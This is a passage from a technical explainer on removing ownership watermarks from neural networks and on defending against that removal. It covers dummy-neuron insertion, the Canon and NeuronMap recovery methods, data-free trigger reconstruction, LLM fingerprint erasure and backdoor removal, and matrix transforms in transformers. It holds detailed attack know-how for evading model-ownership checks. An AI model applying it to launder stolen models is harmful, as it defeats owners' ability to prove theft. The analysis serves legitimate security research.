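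The thief adds neurons to the last hidden layer first and works back towards the input. Suppose two copies of a neuron in the second hidden layer both have incoming weights (1, 2). The thief then adds a cancelling pair to the first hidden layer, with outgoing weights 3 and −3 towards one copy, and −1 and 1 towards the other. The copies' incoming weights become (1, 2, 3, −3) and (1, 2, −1, 1). These weights no longer look related, but the copies still respond identically because the pair adds nothing to either. Copies keep proportional incoming weights only in the first hidden layer, since the thief can't add anything to the model's input.

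Another trick, kernel expansion, makes the filters larger. Surrounding a 3×3 filter with a ring of zeros makes it 5×5 without changing what it computes, as long as the layer's input is also padded by one more pixel on each side. Because the zeros would reveal the change, the thief splits each neuron in the previous layer into two copies and fills the rings of the filters applied to them with opposite values, so that the two copies' contributions cancel.

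### An extractor that can't run, or reads the wrong weights

Uchida's verifier reads 576 weights, nine for each of 64 input channels. If the thief adds three neurons to the previous layer, the number of weights grows to 9 × 67 = 603. They no longer fit the secret matrix, and the program stops with an error. Eight of the nine schemes fail this way. The exception is Greedy Residuals, which reduces any number of weights to a fixed number of values. *DeepEclipse* (2024), which describes another attack that restructures layers, records this failure as "no signature".

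Causing an error message does little to help the thief, because the judge can cut the layer back to its expected size and try again. Yan and colleagues did this by deleting the neurons with the smallest average weights, in absolute value, until the shape was right. But the dummy neurons' weights are about as large as the real neurons', so this rule deletes some real neurons and keeps some dummies, and the verifier then runs on a mixture of the two.

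A single wrong deletion can put several neurons out of place. If a layer holds neurons A, B, C and D, the thief might insert X after A. A judge who then deletes D instead of X gets A, X, B, C, where three of the four places hold the wrong neuron. This is probably why so few additions are enough.

### Fewer than 5% added neurons

Yan and colleagues report that in most cases the rescaled bit error rate passed 50% before they had added 5% more neurons, with no change in the models' performance. They rescaled each scheme's error rate so that its decision threshold falls at 50%. The threshold for Uchida's scheme is 43.86%, so a rescaled rate of 50% means that 43.86% of the bits were wrong, which is still close to what an unrelated model would give.

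Some figures for individual schemes also seem to be rescaled. For DeepSigns with split neurons, the paper reports 47.59%, which is exactly the rescaled value for 65 wrong bits out of 160. The true error rate would then be 40.63%, and an unrelated model would have a rate that low only about once in 100 tries. By the paper's own rule, this watermark survived, although Yan and colleagues write that the attack completely confused the verifier. The same calculation reduces RIGA's reported 76.04% to 65%.

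It's also hard to tell how much of the damage the added neurons did by themselves. The full attack shuffles every widened layer, and shuffling alone was enough to break most of these schemes. But Yan and colleagues say that Lottery Verification would hold up well if its verifier handled the change in size properly. That could hardly be true of a shuffled model, since shuffling had already made Lottery's QR code unreadable in their earlier experiments. So they may have left the shuffling out of some runs.

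A side experiment with DeepJudge, the model-comparison framework, suggests the same. Yan and colleagues cut the widened layers back to their original size and measured four kinds of distance between the stolen model and the original. DeepJudge classifies a model as a copy when the distance is below a threshold.

| Distance measure | Threshold | NeuronZero | NeuronClique | NeuronSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
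| Neuron output | 1.79 | 3.82 | 259.20 | 0.03 |
| Neuron activation | 6.14 | 113.78 | 8.1 | 1.31 |
| Layer output | 6.89 | 8.16 | 1309.98 | 1.61 |
| Layer activation | 3.01 | 3.17 | 7.97 | 0.88 |

They conclude that DeepJudge fails to recognise the stolen model. That is right for zero neurons and cancelling groups, but with split neurons all four distances are below the threshold, so DeepJudge would still have recognised it. A copy of a neuron responds as the original did, so for a test based on responses it doesn't matter which of the two the judge deletes.

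### Three defenders

Yan and colleagues then asked how much a defender would need to know to undo the attack.

Their least informed defender knows that a model may contain dummy neurons but not how the thief makes them. This defender treats each neuron's weights as a point in space and looks for an odd cluster or outliers. Zero neurons stood out most, and split neurons were the hardest to find. In their conference talk, Yan and colleagues put this approach's accuracy at about 50% and counted it as a failure.

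A skilled defender knows the whole attack but doesn't have the original model. This defender starts at the first hidden layer, where copies still have proportional incoming weights, and repeats the following steps layer by layer:

1. Divide each neuron's incoming weights by their length, and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number.
2. Merge all neurons whose incoming weights are now equal, adding up their outgoing weights.
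3. Delete any neuron whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero.

Take the NeuronSplit example and suppose the thief has scaled one copy by 4. The copies have incoming weights (1, 2) and (4, 8), with output weights 5 and −1. Their lengths are 2.236 and 8.944. After step 1 both have incoming weights (0.447, 0.894), and their output weights are 11.18 and −8.944, which sum to 2.236. The merged neuron responds to (1, 1) with 1.342 and contributes 2.236 × 1.342 = 3, the correct amount. Once the first layer is clean, its dummy neurons no longer disguise the copies in the second, and so on up the network. (In practice the comparison in step 2 needs some tolerance, because scaling by anything but a power of two causes rounding.)

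This procedure removed every dummy neuron, and the watermarks were still unreadable. The last column below undoes the rescaling.

| Scheme | Decision threshold | Rescaled BER | BER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 43.86% | 52.99% | 46.5% |
| RIGA | 42.74% | 54.83% | 46.9% |
| IPR-GAN | 41.96% | 62.37% | 52.3% |
| Greedy Residuals | 43.77% | 51.79% | 45.3% |
| Lottery Verification | 34.50% | 54.45% | 37.6% |
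| DeepSigns | 42.68% | 52.74% | 45.0% |
| IPR-IC | 46.22% | 53.76% | 49.7% |
| DeepIPR | 46.26% | 57.42% | 53.1% |
| Passport-Aware | 45.79% | 54.59% | 50.0% |

Yan and colleagues blame the scale factors. The merged neuron in the example has incoming weights (0.447, 0.894), and the defender can't tell from the stolen model whether the original weights were (1, 2) or (10, 20). If the thief has shuffled the layer's neurons, the defender doesn't know their original order either.

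The best-informed defender also has the original model, as an owner normally does, and can compare it with the cleaned one to recover both order and scale. Yan and colleagues argue that this defender gets the watermark back, but they give no error rates for this case.

### How Canon finds the added neurons

Canon compares responses instead of weights. Copies respond alike however different their incoming weights look, so adding neurons from the last layer backwards doesn't hide them. Jiang and colleagues' procedure runs through the network from input to output, and in each layer it does the following:

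1. Run a fixed set of probe inputs through the suspect model and record one number per neuron and probe. For a filter this is its average output over the picture, after any normalisation and ReLU.
2. Note on which probes each neuron is active, and put neurons with the same pattern in the same bucket.
3. Within each bucket, estimate the ratio between two neurons' responses as the median over the probes. Group them only if their responses stay close to that ratio throughout.
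4. For each group, choose one neuron as the representative and add up the outgoing weights, multiplying each by that neuron's ratio $\alpha_j$ to the representative: $w = \sum_j \alpha_j w_j$.
5. If the sum is close to zero in every layer that receives the group's output, delete the group. Otherwise keep the representative and give it the summed weights.

Here is the small network again after a thief has split the third neuron, added a cancelling pair, and scaled up one neuron of each pair. The probes are (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

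| Neuron | Incoming weights | Output weight | Responses | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 3, 1, 0 | yes, yes, no |
| B | (3, −1) | −2 | 2, 0, 4 | yes, no, yes |
| C | (−2, 1) | 6 | 0, 3, 0 | no, yes, no |
| D | (−4, 2) | −1 | 0, 6, 0 | no, yes, no |
| E | (2, 1) | 3 | 3, 0, 1 | yes, no, yes |
| F | (8, 4) | −0.75 | 12, 0, 4 | yes, no, yes |

C and D share a pattern, and D's responses are twice C's. Their summed weight is 6 + 2 × (−1) = 4, so Canon keeps C with an output weight of 4. B, E and F also share a pattern, but only E and F are proportional, with a ratio of 4. Their summed weight is 3 + 4 × (−0.75) = 0, so Canon deletes both. That leaves A, B and C with output weights 1, −2 and 4, which is the original network.

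In the version that Jiang and colleagues tested, a zero neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all set to zero, so it never activates and passes nothing to the next layer. A real neuron that happens not to activate on the probes still has non-zero outgoing weights, so the rule in step 5 protects it.

When Jiang and colleagues ran Canon on watermarked models that nobody had attacked, it removed no parameters and changed no layer's shape.

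### Additions and concatenations

In a plain stack of layers, a correction to one layer affects only the next. Modern image networks branch, so Canon has to adjust the weights of every layer that receives the corrected layer's output. Step 5 also checks every receiving layer, because a group of neurons could cancel out in one but not in another.

The two lists that a residual block adds together must keep the same neurons in the same positions, which restricts both the thief and Canon. Yan and colleagues therefore add the same proportion of neurons in the same positions on both sides. Canon treats all the layers that meet at such additions as one group with a shared layout, so if it deletes the fifth entry on one side, it also deletes the fifth on the other.

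Inception and DenseNet networks instead join the branches' outputs end to end. There Canon can clean each branch separately, with matrices $M_1$ and $M_2$, and the layer that reads the joined list absorbs

$$\begin{pmatrix} M_1 & 0 \\ 0 & M_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros mean that neurons from different branches never mix.

### What the 100% recovery measures

Jiang and colleagues tested Canon on four image networks: ResNet-18 and EfficientNet, which rely on additions, and InceptionV3 and DenseNet, which rely on concatenations. They trained each network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with each of the nine schemes. They attacked each marked model in five ways: with each of the three constructions alone, with a random sequence of all three, and with a separate sequence for each group of layers that meet at an addition. The attacks added 20% or 50% more neurons at each step, and shuffled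 and rescaled one chosen layer. All 360 combinations counted as recovered, and accuracy never changed. Another 180 combinations with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, some of which doubled the width of every layer, also counted as recovered.

The nine schemes are the ones Yan and colleagues used, but here all of them, even IPR-GAN and IPR-IC, mark image classifiers. The experiments include no recurrent networks.

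Canon as described above cannot determine the original order or scale. In the example, it could have kept D instead of C, with incoming weights (−4, 2) and an output weight of 2. The 100% comes from a further step that uses the owner's clean model. This step matches each neuron in the recovered layer with the most similar one in the clean layer, allowing for reordering and optionally for scaling, and checks that the largest remaining difference is below a tolerance. If it is, Jiang and colleagues count the recovery as successful and treat the verifier as if it were reading the clean model. They call this a certificate.

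They also report the ordinary verifier's results on Canon's output without that step. The table shows the share of matching bits for ResNet-18 on MNIST with 20% added neurons in cancelling groups.

| Scheme | After the attack | Canon alone | Canon and the owner's model | Canon alone, if the thief didn't shuffle or rescale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida | 53.1% | 57.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Greedy Residuals | 48.4% | 50.0% | 100% | 50.8% |
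| Lottery Verification | 50.0% | 47.7% | 100% | 50.8% |
| IPR-GAN | 57.0% | 51.6% | 100% | 100% |
| RIGA | 45.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| IPR-IC | 47.7% | 53.1% | 100% | 93.0% |
| DeepSigns | 55.5% | 48.4% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepIPR | 40.6% | 53.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Passport-Aware | 57.0% | 51.6% | 100% | 100% |

Eight of the nine watermarks are still unreadable without the owner's original model. Jiang and colleagues present Canon as a method that doesn't require that model, which is true of removing the dummy neurons but not of reading most of the watermarks. Their results agree with Yan and colleagues' 2023 finding that a defender without the original can clean up the model but can't read the watermark.

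The last column shows that shuffling and scaling cause most of the difficulty in this case. Split neurons are harder to handle. Even when the thief neither shuffled nor rescaled the neurons, Canon alone recovered only 54.5% to 62.5% of the bits for every scheme except RIGA. Jiang and colleagues explain that merging copies can itself change the order of the neurons, because Canon does not favor the copy in the right position.

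RIGA's high score is odd and may not help the watermark's owner. Its trained extractor would produce the same score if it had learned to return the owner's message for almost any reasonable weights. Testing it on unrelated models would show whether it had, but Jiang and colleagues don't report such a test. The scores after the attack also need some caution, because DeepIPR scores exactly 40.62% under every attack on all four MNIST networks. That looks more like a default value for an extractor that couldn't run than a real measurement.

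The certificate is itself strong evidence. The relative difference between the matched weights and the owner's was 0.0000, even when the tolerance was only 0.001. If a whole layer of a suspect model agrees this closely with a copy the owner registered years ago, a judge has little need to read the watermark as well.

That precision depends on the thief making only limited changes, though. The certificate Jiang and colleagues describe reorders only a layer's own neurons, so the incoming weights must already be in the owner's order. If the thief shuffles every layer, the judge has to align the layers one after another from the input upwards, as De Sousa Trias and colleagues did. All the dummy neurons in these tests were exact copies or exact zeros. Jiang and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning the widened model or adding a little noise to each copy, either of which would mean the copies no longer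 match.

### Cancelling groups without copies

Canon assumes that dummy neurons give themselves away as zeros or as proportional copies. Jiang and colleagues argue that the thief can't avoid this, because otherwise the model's outputs would change. That holds for the three published constructions, but ReLU allows others. For any number $a$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a) = a$$

The thief picks two random weight vectors $u$ and $v$ and adds six neurons with incoming weights $u$, $-u$, $v$, $-v$, $u+v$ and $-(u+v)$. Their outgoing weights are 1, −1, 1, −1, −1 and 1, all multiplied by the same arbitrary vector. If $a = u \cdot x$ and $b = v \cdot x$, the neurons' total contribution is proportional to $a + b - (a + b) = 0$. For example, with $a = 2$ and $b = -5$, the six responses are 2, 0, 0, 5, 0 and 3, and their weighted sum is 2 − 5 + 3 = 0.

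No two of these neurons are positive multiples of each other, and $u$ and $-u$ are never active on the same input, so Canon would put them in different buckets and leave them in the model. A judge could also search for sets of responses that add up to zero in some combination, but this takes much more searching than comparing pairs. It also needs more probes than the layer has neurons, because otherwise every layer would appear to contain such combinations by chance.

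### Attention and layer normalisation

Canon treats attention and layer normalisation as barriers, meaning that it doesn't carry a correction across them. All four test networks are convolutional.

For layer normalisation the restriction usually matters little, because the thief can't easily add neurons there either. If a layer outputs 3 and 1, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. A duplicate of the 3 raises the mean to 2.33 and lowers the variance to 0.89, so every normalised value changes. (Yan and colleagues list group normalisation among the layers their attack can handle, but they treat its mean and variance as stored numbers, which is correct only for batch normalisation.) But a thief who duplicates every neuron gets 3, 1, 3, 1, with the same mean and variance as before. This keeps the model's outputs unchanged, and Canon would have to leave the duplicates in place.

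These barriers rule out most of a transformer. The responses that pass from block to block go through layer normalisation repeatedly, and the attention layers are excluded too. That leaves the hidden layer inside each feed-forward part, which normally has no normalisation of its own. Canon's merging should work there, though nobody seems to have tried it.

### Does NeuronMap cope with added neurons?

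Even with the owner's records, which the judge needs anyway, NeuronMap may not be enough against NeuronSplit, because NeuronSplit copies neurons that the owner has already trained, and the copies respond exactly as the originals did. Li and colleagues expected NeuronMap to cope with added neurons, arguing that if these could behave like the originals, "the training of the network would be unnecessary". That argument is reasonable for neurons the thief has to invent, but not for copies. Li and colleagues ran no experiment with added neurons.

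Their algorithm also handles the extra rows badly. If the original layer has $O$ neurons and the suspect layer has more, it matches only the first $O$ neurons of the suspect layer and discards the rest. This works if the thief adds the dummies at the end, but not if the thief shuffles the layer. With 26 dummies added to a layer of 512 (about 5%), around 25 would land among the first 512 places, so the algorithm would discard about 25 real neurons.

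A single copy is enough to cause trouble in the small network. The owner recorded the responses of the three neurons to the probes (1, 1) and (−1, 1) as (3, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 3). Suppose the thief splits the third neuron and puts both copies first, so the suspect layer's responses are (0, 3), (0, 3), (3, 1) and (2, 0).

| Suspect neuron | What it really is | NeuronMap's match | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|
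| (0, 3) | Third neuron | Third neuron | 1 |
| (0, 3) | Third neuron, second copy | First neuron | 0.3 |
| (3, 1) | First neuron | Second neuron | 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | Second neuron | Discarded | none |

The second copy's proper place is already taken, so it goes in the first neuron's place. The real first neuron then goes in the second's place, and the real second neuron is left out. With the verifier from the earlier example, the message 110 now comes out as 011. The mark would have survived if the judge had matched the neurons correctly.

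The judge can fix this by searching in the other direction, looking through the whole suspect layer for the best match to each of the owner's neurons and ignoring whatever is left over. The owner's first and second neurons then match the third and fourth rows exactly, and the third neuron can be matched to either copy. This should also handle the six-neuron groups that Canon would miss, since those groups resemble nothing in the owner's records.

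The judge can read a watermark in the responses from either copy, after correcting its scale. A watermark in the weights takes more work, because it also depends on the previous layer. Suppose a neuron in the marked layer has a weight of 4 on its input from a neuron in the previous layer, and the thief splits that earlier neuron into two copies with weights of 9 and −5. A judge who picks one copy will read 9 or −5. To recover the 4, the judge has to match both copies to the same original, multiply each weight by its copy's scale factor, and add the results, as Canon does when it merges a group.

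## Why these attacks need no data, and what they cost beside fine-tuning

A thief who fine-tunes, prunes or distils a stolen model ends up with a different function, and needs data to measure or repair the damage. The transforms described so far need no data, because each uses a mathematical identity that guarantees the same output for every possible input.

### What the older attacks use data for

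Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, in the hope that the watermark fades as the weights change. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error between the model's answers and the correct ones, so it needs inputs and usually labels. A thief could let the stolen model label new pictures, but a model trained on its own answers has almost no error to reduce. Lukas and colleagues therefore used true labels for ordinary fine-tuning, and used the model's own labels only after resetting its last layer to random values.

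Distillation trains a new model to imitate the outputs of the stolen one. The new model has its own weights, so a watermark in the old weights generally does not carry over. But the thief needs many inputs and a full training run.

Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, which takes no data, but a thief without data can't tell whether it has harmed the model. In the three-neuron network from earlier, suppose the thief prunes one weight of the second hidden neuron, changing its incoming weights from (3, −1) to (3, 0). For the input (1, 1) the output changes from −1 to −3, but for (−1, 1) it stays at 13. Whether the pruning has done any harm therefore depends on which inputs the model receives in use.

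Even an attack aimed at one watermarking scheme can require fine-tuning. Lukas and colleagues' weight shifting attack on Uchida's watermark subtracts $\lambda$ times the average filter from every filter and adds a little noise. Uchida's verifier reads the average filter $w$, which becomes $(1-\lambda)w$ apart from the noise. A $\lambda$ of 1 leaves only noise, and a larger $\lambda$ tends to reverse every bit. Shifting the filters also lowers the model's accuracy, so the attack has to end with fine-tuning.

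### An identity leaves nothing to repair

The proof that reordering and positive scaling cancel out holds for any list of numbers $x$ as input, and the same is true for sign flips and dummy neurons. The thief therefore doesn't have to know whether the model classifies photographs or heart traces. The thief can also test the code on random numbers, because a correct transform gives the same outputs on those too, up to rounding.

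Lukas and colleagues list their feature permutation attack among those that need unlabelled data from the model's domain. The reordering uses no such data, so they probably assigned the requirement to a whole group of attacks that modify a model.

This argument applies only to transforms that leave the outputs exactly unchanged. If a thief rescaled neurons before GELU, which doesn't preserve scaling, the outputs would change, and the thief would again need data to find out how much the change mattered.

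### Counting the operations

For a convolutional layer with $O$ filters, $I$ input channels and $s \times s$ kernels, the attack makes one pass over the $OIs^2$ weights. It multiplies each weight by its filter's factor and divides it by its input channel's factor, which takes two operations per weight. Reordering only moves numbers in memory.

Training uses each weight far more often. For every picture, the layer applies each weight at $P$ positions, and working out the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic again. One pass over $N$ training pictures therefore costs about $3NP$ multiplications per weight, so that

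$$\frac{\text{one training pass}}{\text{the attack}} \approx \frac{3NP}{2}$$

The ratio of fine-tuning's operations to the attack's does not depend on how many weights the layer has. In the usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, each of the last convolutional layers has 512 3×3 filters over 512 input channels, or 2,359,296 weights, and applies them at 16 positions per image. The attack needs about 4.7 million operations for one of these layers. One pass of fine-tuning over the 50,000 training images needs about 5.7 trillion for the same layer, or 1.2 million times as many.

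Adding dummy neurons also takes little compute, but it slows down every later use of the stolen model. Making every layer 5% wider gives a middle layer about 10% more weights.

### The timed comparison

Li and colleagues timed their attack on six networks, using four 2018-model graphics cards. They compared it with plain pruning, which set randomly chosen weights to zero, and with fine-pruning, which followed the pruning with twenty passes of training on the original data. Their attack did not reduce any network's performance.

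| Network | Linear attack | Fine-pruning | Fine-pruning takes | Lost to fine-pruning | Lost to plain pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 3.9 s | 29.4 s | 8 times as long | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| LeNet | 3.3 s | 68.9 s | 21 times | 1.73 points | 54.10 points |
| ResNet-34 | 11.0 s | 418.5 s | 38 times | 3.57 points | 55.41 points |
| Transformer | 2.4 s | 87.9 s | 36 times | 0.33 | 2.03 |
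| ResNet-101 | 42.6 s | 2,859.2 s | 67 times | 3.28 points | 39.30 points |
| RoBERTa | 103.4 s | 1,685.4 s | 16 times | 2.91 points | 11.19 points |

For the autoencoder and the Transformer, the last two columns give the increase in a loss, which has no natural scale. For the other four models, the columns give percentage points of accuracy.

The last two columns also show roughly how much data helps a thief. ResNet-34 lost 55.41 points after pruning alone and 3.57 after pruning followed by training, though the two attacks may not have removed the same share of the weights.

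These ratios are far smaller than 1.2 million, mainly because the linear attack spends very little of its time on arithmetic. RoBERTa's file of about 1.1 gigabytes holds roughly 280 million weights, and a graphics card can multiply all of them twice in well under a second. The rest of the 103 seconds probably went on loading the model, building the matrices and similar overhead. Li and colleagues transformed only the two marked layers in these runs, but if most of the time is overhead, transforming every layer shouldn't take much longer.

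The comparison may also understate how long fine-pruning takes. Li and colleagues had prepared their ResNet-101 on a tenth of ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million photographs. If they repaired it on the same tenth, a thief who used all of ImageNet would need about ten times as long.

### Did fine-pruning remove the marks?

Li and colleagues write that they stopped pruning and fine-pruning once the AUC of every verifier had dropped below 0.6. But in their tests of NeuronMap, the same marks survived fine-pruning with AUCs between 0.93 and 1.00. Either these were different runs or one of the descriptions is wrong. They mention twenty passes of training in both places but don't give a pruning rate in either.

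The most likely explanation is that the timed runs used heavier pruning. LeNet lost 54.10 points to plain pruning in those runs, close to the 55.0 points it lost in a separate test that removed 60% of its weights. Fine-pruning at that rate could well have erased watermarks that survived milder fine-pruning.

The linear attack is much faster whether or not the times in the table belong to the milder runs. If they do, removing the marks would have taken still more pruning and repair, and the gap would be wider. The accuracy figures are less certain, because the 3.28 points that ResNet-101 lost may come from a run that removed its marks or from one that failed to.

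Linear transforms have another advantage that the stopping rule hides. A real thief doesn't have the owner's verifier, so they can't watch the AUC fall and stop at the right moment. Anyone who prunes or fine-tunes has to guess how far to go, and going too far reduces accuracy. With a linear transform, the thief can change every neuron as much as the number format allows without reducing accuracy.

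### Black-box marks survive

Because the outputs stay the same, the owner's triggers still work, and an owner who embedded both kinds of mark keeps the black-box one.

The surviving mark usually contains less information. Of the eight black-box schemes in Lukas and colleagues' survey, five are "zero-bit", meaning that the verifier learns only whether the mark is present. Such a mark can't encode the owner's name, although a registered set of triggers can link it to the owner.

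To remove this mark as well, the thief has to change what the model does.

### Making the missing data from the model

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dehydration*, attacked ten black-box schemes for image classifiers, five of them without any data. In place of data, they used images reconstructed from the stolen model. Watermarked models train on their triggers repeatedly, so they expected the weights to hold enough information to produce images similar to the triggers.

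The data-free version of the attack has four steps:

1. For each class, start with 250 random images and adjust them until the model assigns them to that class.
2. Add random noise to the images and to the model's weights, and measure how often each class keeps its images. If one class is much more stable than the rest, take it to be the label that the owner gave to all the triggers.
3. Split that class's 250 images in half, according to how strongly they activate the neurons that respond most consistently to the class. The half with the stronger activations stands in for ordinary pictures, and the other half for triggers.
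4. Fine-tune the model for ten passes. The stand-ins for ordinary pictures keep their label, and the stand-ins for triggers get random wrong ones.

In the first step, batch normalisation helps, because its stored means $\mu_l$ and variances $\sigma_l^2$ reflect the triggers as well as the ordinary pictures. Lu and colleagues adjust the batch of images $B$ so that it reproduces these numbers, by keeping the following sum small:

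$$\sum_l \lVert \mu_l(B) - \mu_l \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(B) - \sigma_l^2 \rVert^2$$

The sum leaves out the last two normalisation layers to constrain the images less. It helps but is not essential, since the attack also worked on a LeNet without normalisation layers.

The method works without data only when all the triggers share one label, as they do in the five schemes below. Content stamps text on ordinary pictures, and Noise adds random noise to them. Unrelated takes its triggers from another dataset, and Piracy sets certain pixels to extreme values. EWE adds small squares and trains the model to process the triggers much like ordinary pictures. The percentages in brackets are the thresholds that Lu and colleagues derived from 20 unmarked models. The table gives match rates without the rescaling that they applied.

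| Mark | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Triggers still matching | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Triggers still matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 93.8% → 89.8% | 3% (10.4%) | 76.3% → 70.0% | 4% (2.4%) |
| Noise | 94.1% → 88.6% | 0% (47.0%) | 76.7% → 72.2% | 5% (1.5%) |
| Unrelated | 93.7% → 88.8% | 2% (9.3%) | 75.9% → 61.1% | 20% (3.1%) |
| Piracy | 93.3% → 90.0% | 3% (19.7%) | 73.7% → 71.1% | 3% (16.7%) |
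| EWE | 94.0% → 90.7% | 1% (4.5%) | 67.7% → 57.5% | 21% (0.6%) |

The attack removed all five watermarks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 to 5.5 points. On CIFAR-100, only Piracy fell below its threshold. Content and Noise stayed above theirs by a few triggers in a hundred, which would be weak evidence in a dispute, but about a fifth of the triggers for Unrelated and EWE still worked. Those two models also lost 14.8 and 10.2 points of accuracy, respectively. Lu and colleagues' claim of data-free removal on five schemes therefore holds only for the two easier datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

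With 1,000 labelled pictures, 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the improved attack removed all ten watermarks. The accuracy loss for the five schemes in the table shrank to between 0.7 and 1.9 points, so even a little real data restores most of the lost accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same pictures removed only three of the ten watermarks, and those three models lost between 8 and 27 points of accuracy.

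A thief with no data has no labelled pictures to measure these losses with, and so can't tell whether accuracy has dropped by 3 points or by 15. The reconstruction also takes more work when there are more classes, because the thief has to make images for each class before finding the right one.

Ten passes of fine-tuning would probably leave a white-box mark readable, since Li and colleagues' marks survived twenty. A thief who faces both kinds of mark would therefore need both attacks. The thief would probably do better to run Neural Dehydration first, because extreme scale factors would unbalance the sum above and make the training harder. The owner can't prevent this, but the thief has to give up some accuracy.

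### What removal by training costs now

Removing black-box marks from language models by training now takes far fewer resources than it used to. These marks, often called fingerprints, are usually secret prompts with prearranged replies. In *MEraser*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed three kinds from models with seven billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on 300 dialogues whose replies didn't match the questions, which broke the link between the secret prompts and their replies. They then repaired the model with 600 normal dialogues.

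The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, and ran on four consumer graphics cards. The first stage took 5 to 50 passes and the second 5 to 10, so each model processed at most 21,000 dialogues in total. The share of secret prompts that still worked fell from 100% to 0% for every watermark on all three main test models.

The repair was less complete. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. For the watermark that was hardest to remove, it rose from 4.80 to 17.33 in Llama 2 and then fell only to 7.31. Zhang and colleagues describe the recovered values as close to the originals, which overstates the recovery in this case. For the other two watermarks, perplexity ended up lower than before the attack, probably because embedding them had harmed the models.

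*MEraser* gives no running times, but *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives them for a similar task, removing malicious backdoors. The defender plants a second backdoor and then trains it away, hoping that this also removes the original, unknown one. Both stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics card, and the removal used 200 examples. But in one test where the two backdoors had different purposes, the original still worked 61.62% of the time, down from 79.80%.

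Fine-tuning that doesn't target the mark removes it less reliably. With 6,000 ordinary dialogues, Zhang and colleagues erased one of their three marks from Llama 2 and nearly erased another, but the third still worked every time. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most marks survived fine-tuning on public collections of general instructions and medical conversations.

Marks that identify a model's text can take much more training to weaken. A typical test, in *MarkTune* (2025), runs for 1,500 steps, each using 64 passages of 512 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 49 million tokens in total. In *OpenStamp* (2026), training for 2,500 steps on about 60 million tokens weakened every mark tested on Llama 2. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), after 1,000 steps, detectors with a 1% false alarm rate still recognised 60.4% and 65.5% of the marked texts from two models with the paper's new mark, and between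 17.2% and 38.5% for two older marks.

The usefulness of a data-free attack therefore depends on the model. A thief with a medical image classifier may have no patients' scans to train on, but anyone can download enough dialogues or web text to fine-tune a general language model. Data is still an obstacle for specialised models. *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) points out that developers often train on generated data because they lack real examples, and would need those same examples to remove a mark by fine-tuning. For a general model, the main advantage of a linear transform is that it leaves the outputs unchanged.

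A thief who offers the model as an online service may not need to train it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, evaded ten black-box schemes, eight completely and the other two for 94% and 65% of the secret prompts. A marked model gives its prearranged reply with high confidence, so in one attack the service discards the few most likely tokens at the start of each answer, which prevents the exact reply from appearing. Other attacks reject secret prompts that look like gibberish, or learn the statistical pattern of the mark and suppress it.

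These tricks work only while the thief controls how the model runs. A judge who obtains the model's files can run it without the filters and try the secret prompts.

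## Transformers allow a larger set of output-preserving transforms

A thief can reorder and rescale the neurons of a ReLU layer without changing the model's outputs, but can't mix two neurons, because ReLU acts on each one separately. Most language models are transformers, which in several places multiply by two weight matrices in a row with no activation function in between. Under Godfrey and colleagues' rule for such layers, the thief can multiply the first matrix by any invertible matrix and cancel the change in the second.

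### Attention, feed-forward layers and the residual stream

A transformer looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers per token. In LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, each row has 4,096 numbers. The token's row then passes through a stack of blocks, each of which computes an update from it and adds the update back. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream. An output matrix turns the final sum into a score for every possible next token.

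Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block contains several heads, and each head has four weight matrices. For a token with list $x$, the head computes a query $xW_Q$, a key $xW_K$ and a value $xW_V$. (In papers on transformers, lists are usually rows, so the matrices go on the right.) The head multiplies the token's query by the keys of the other tokens, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and averages the values with those weights. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, turns the average into an update for the residual stream.

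Feed-forward blocks process each token separately, with one hidden layer. A normalisation step comes before each block.

### Values and outputs

If a head gives token $n$ the attention weight $a_n$, its update is

$$\Big(\sum_n a_n x_n W_V\Big)W_O$$

The attention weights are plain numbers, so nothing between $W_V$ and $W_O$ treats one neuron differently from another. The thief picks any invertible matrix $C$ and makes two replacements:

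$$W_V \to W_V C, \qquad W_O \to C^{-1}W_O$$

The product $W_V C C^{-1} W_O$ equals $W_V W_O$, so the update stays the same. Here is a head with two neurons:

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad C^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The thief's version has

$$W_V C = \begin{pmatrix}4&3\\7&4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}W_O = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

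For the input (1, 1), the original head computes the value (4, 3) and the thief's head computes (11, 7), but both send (11, 3) to the residual stream. Each entry of the thief's value mixes the two original neurons, since 11 = 2 × 4 + 3 and 7 = 4 + 3.

Every head can have its own $C$, and the thief can also reorder the heads. In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, so those heads must also share a $C$. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which presents a method for compressing language models, points this out for the special case of rotations. The thief should avoid a $C$ that is close to having no inverse, because it would magnify rounding errors.

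### Queries and keys

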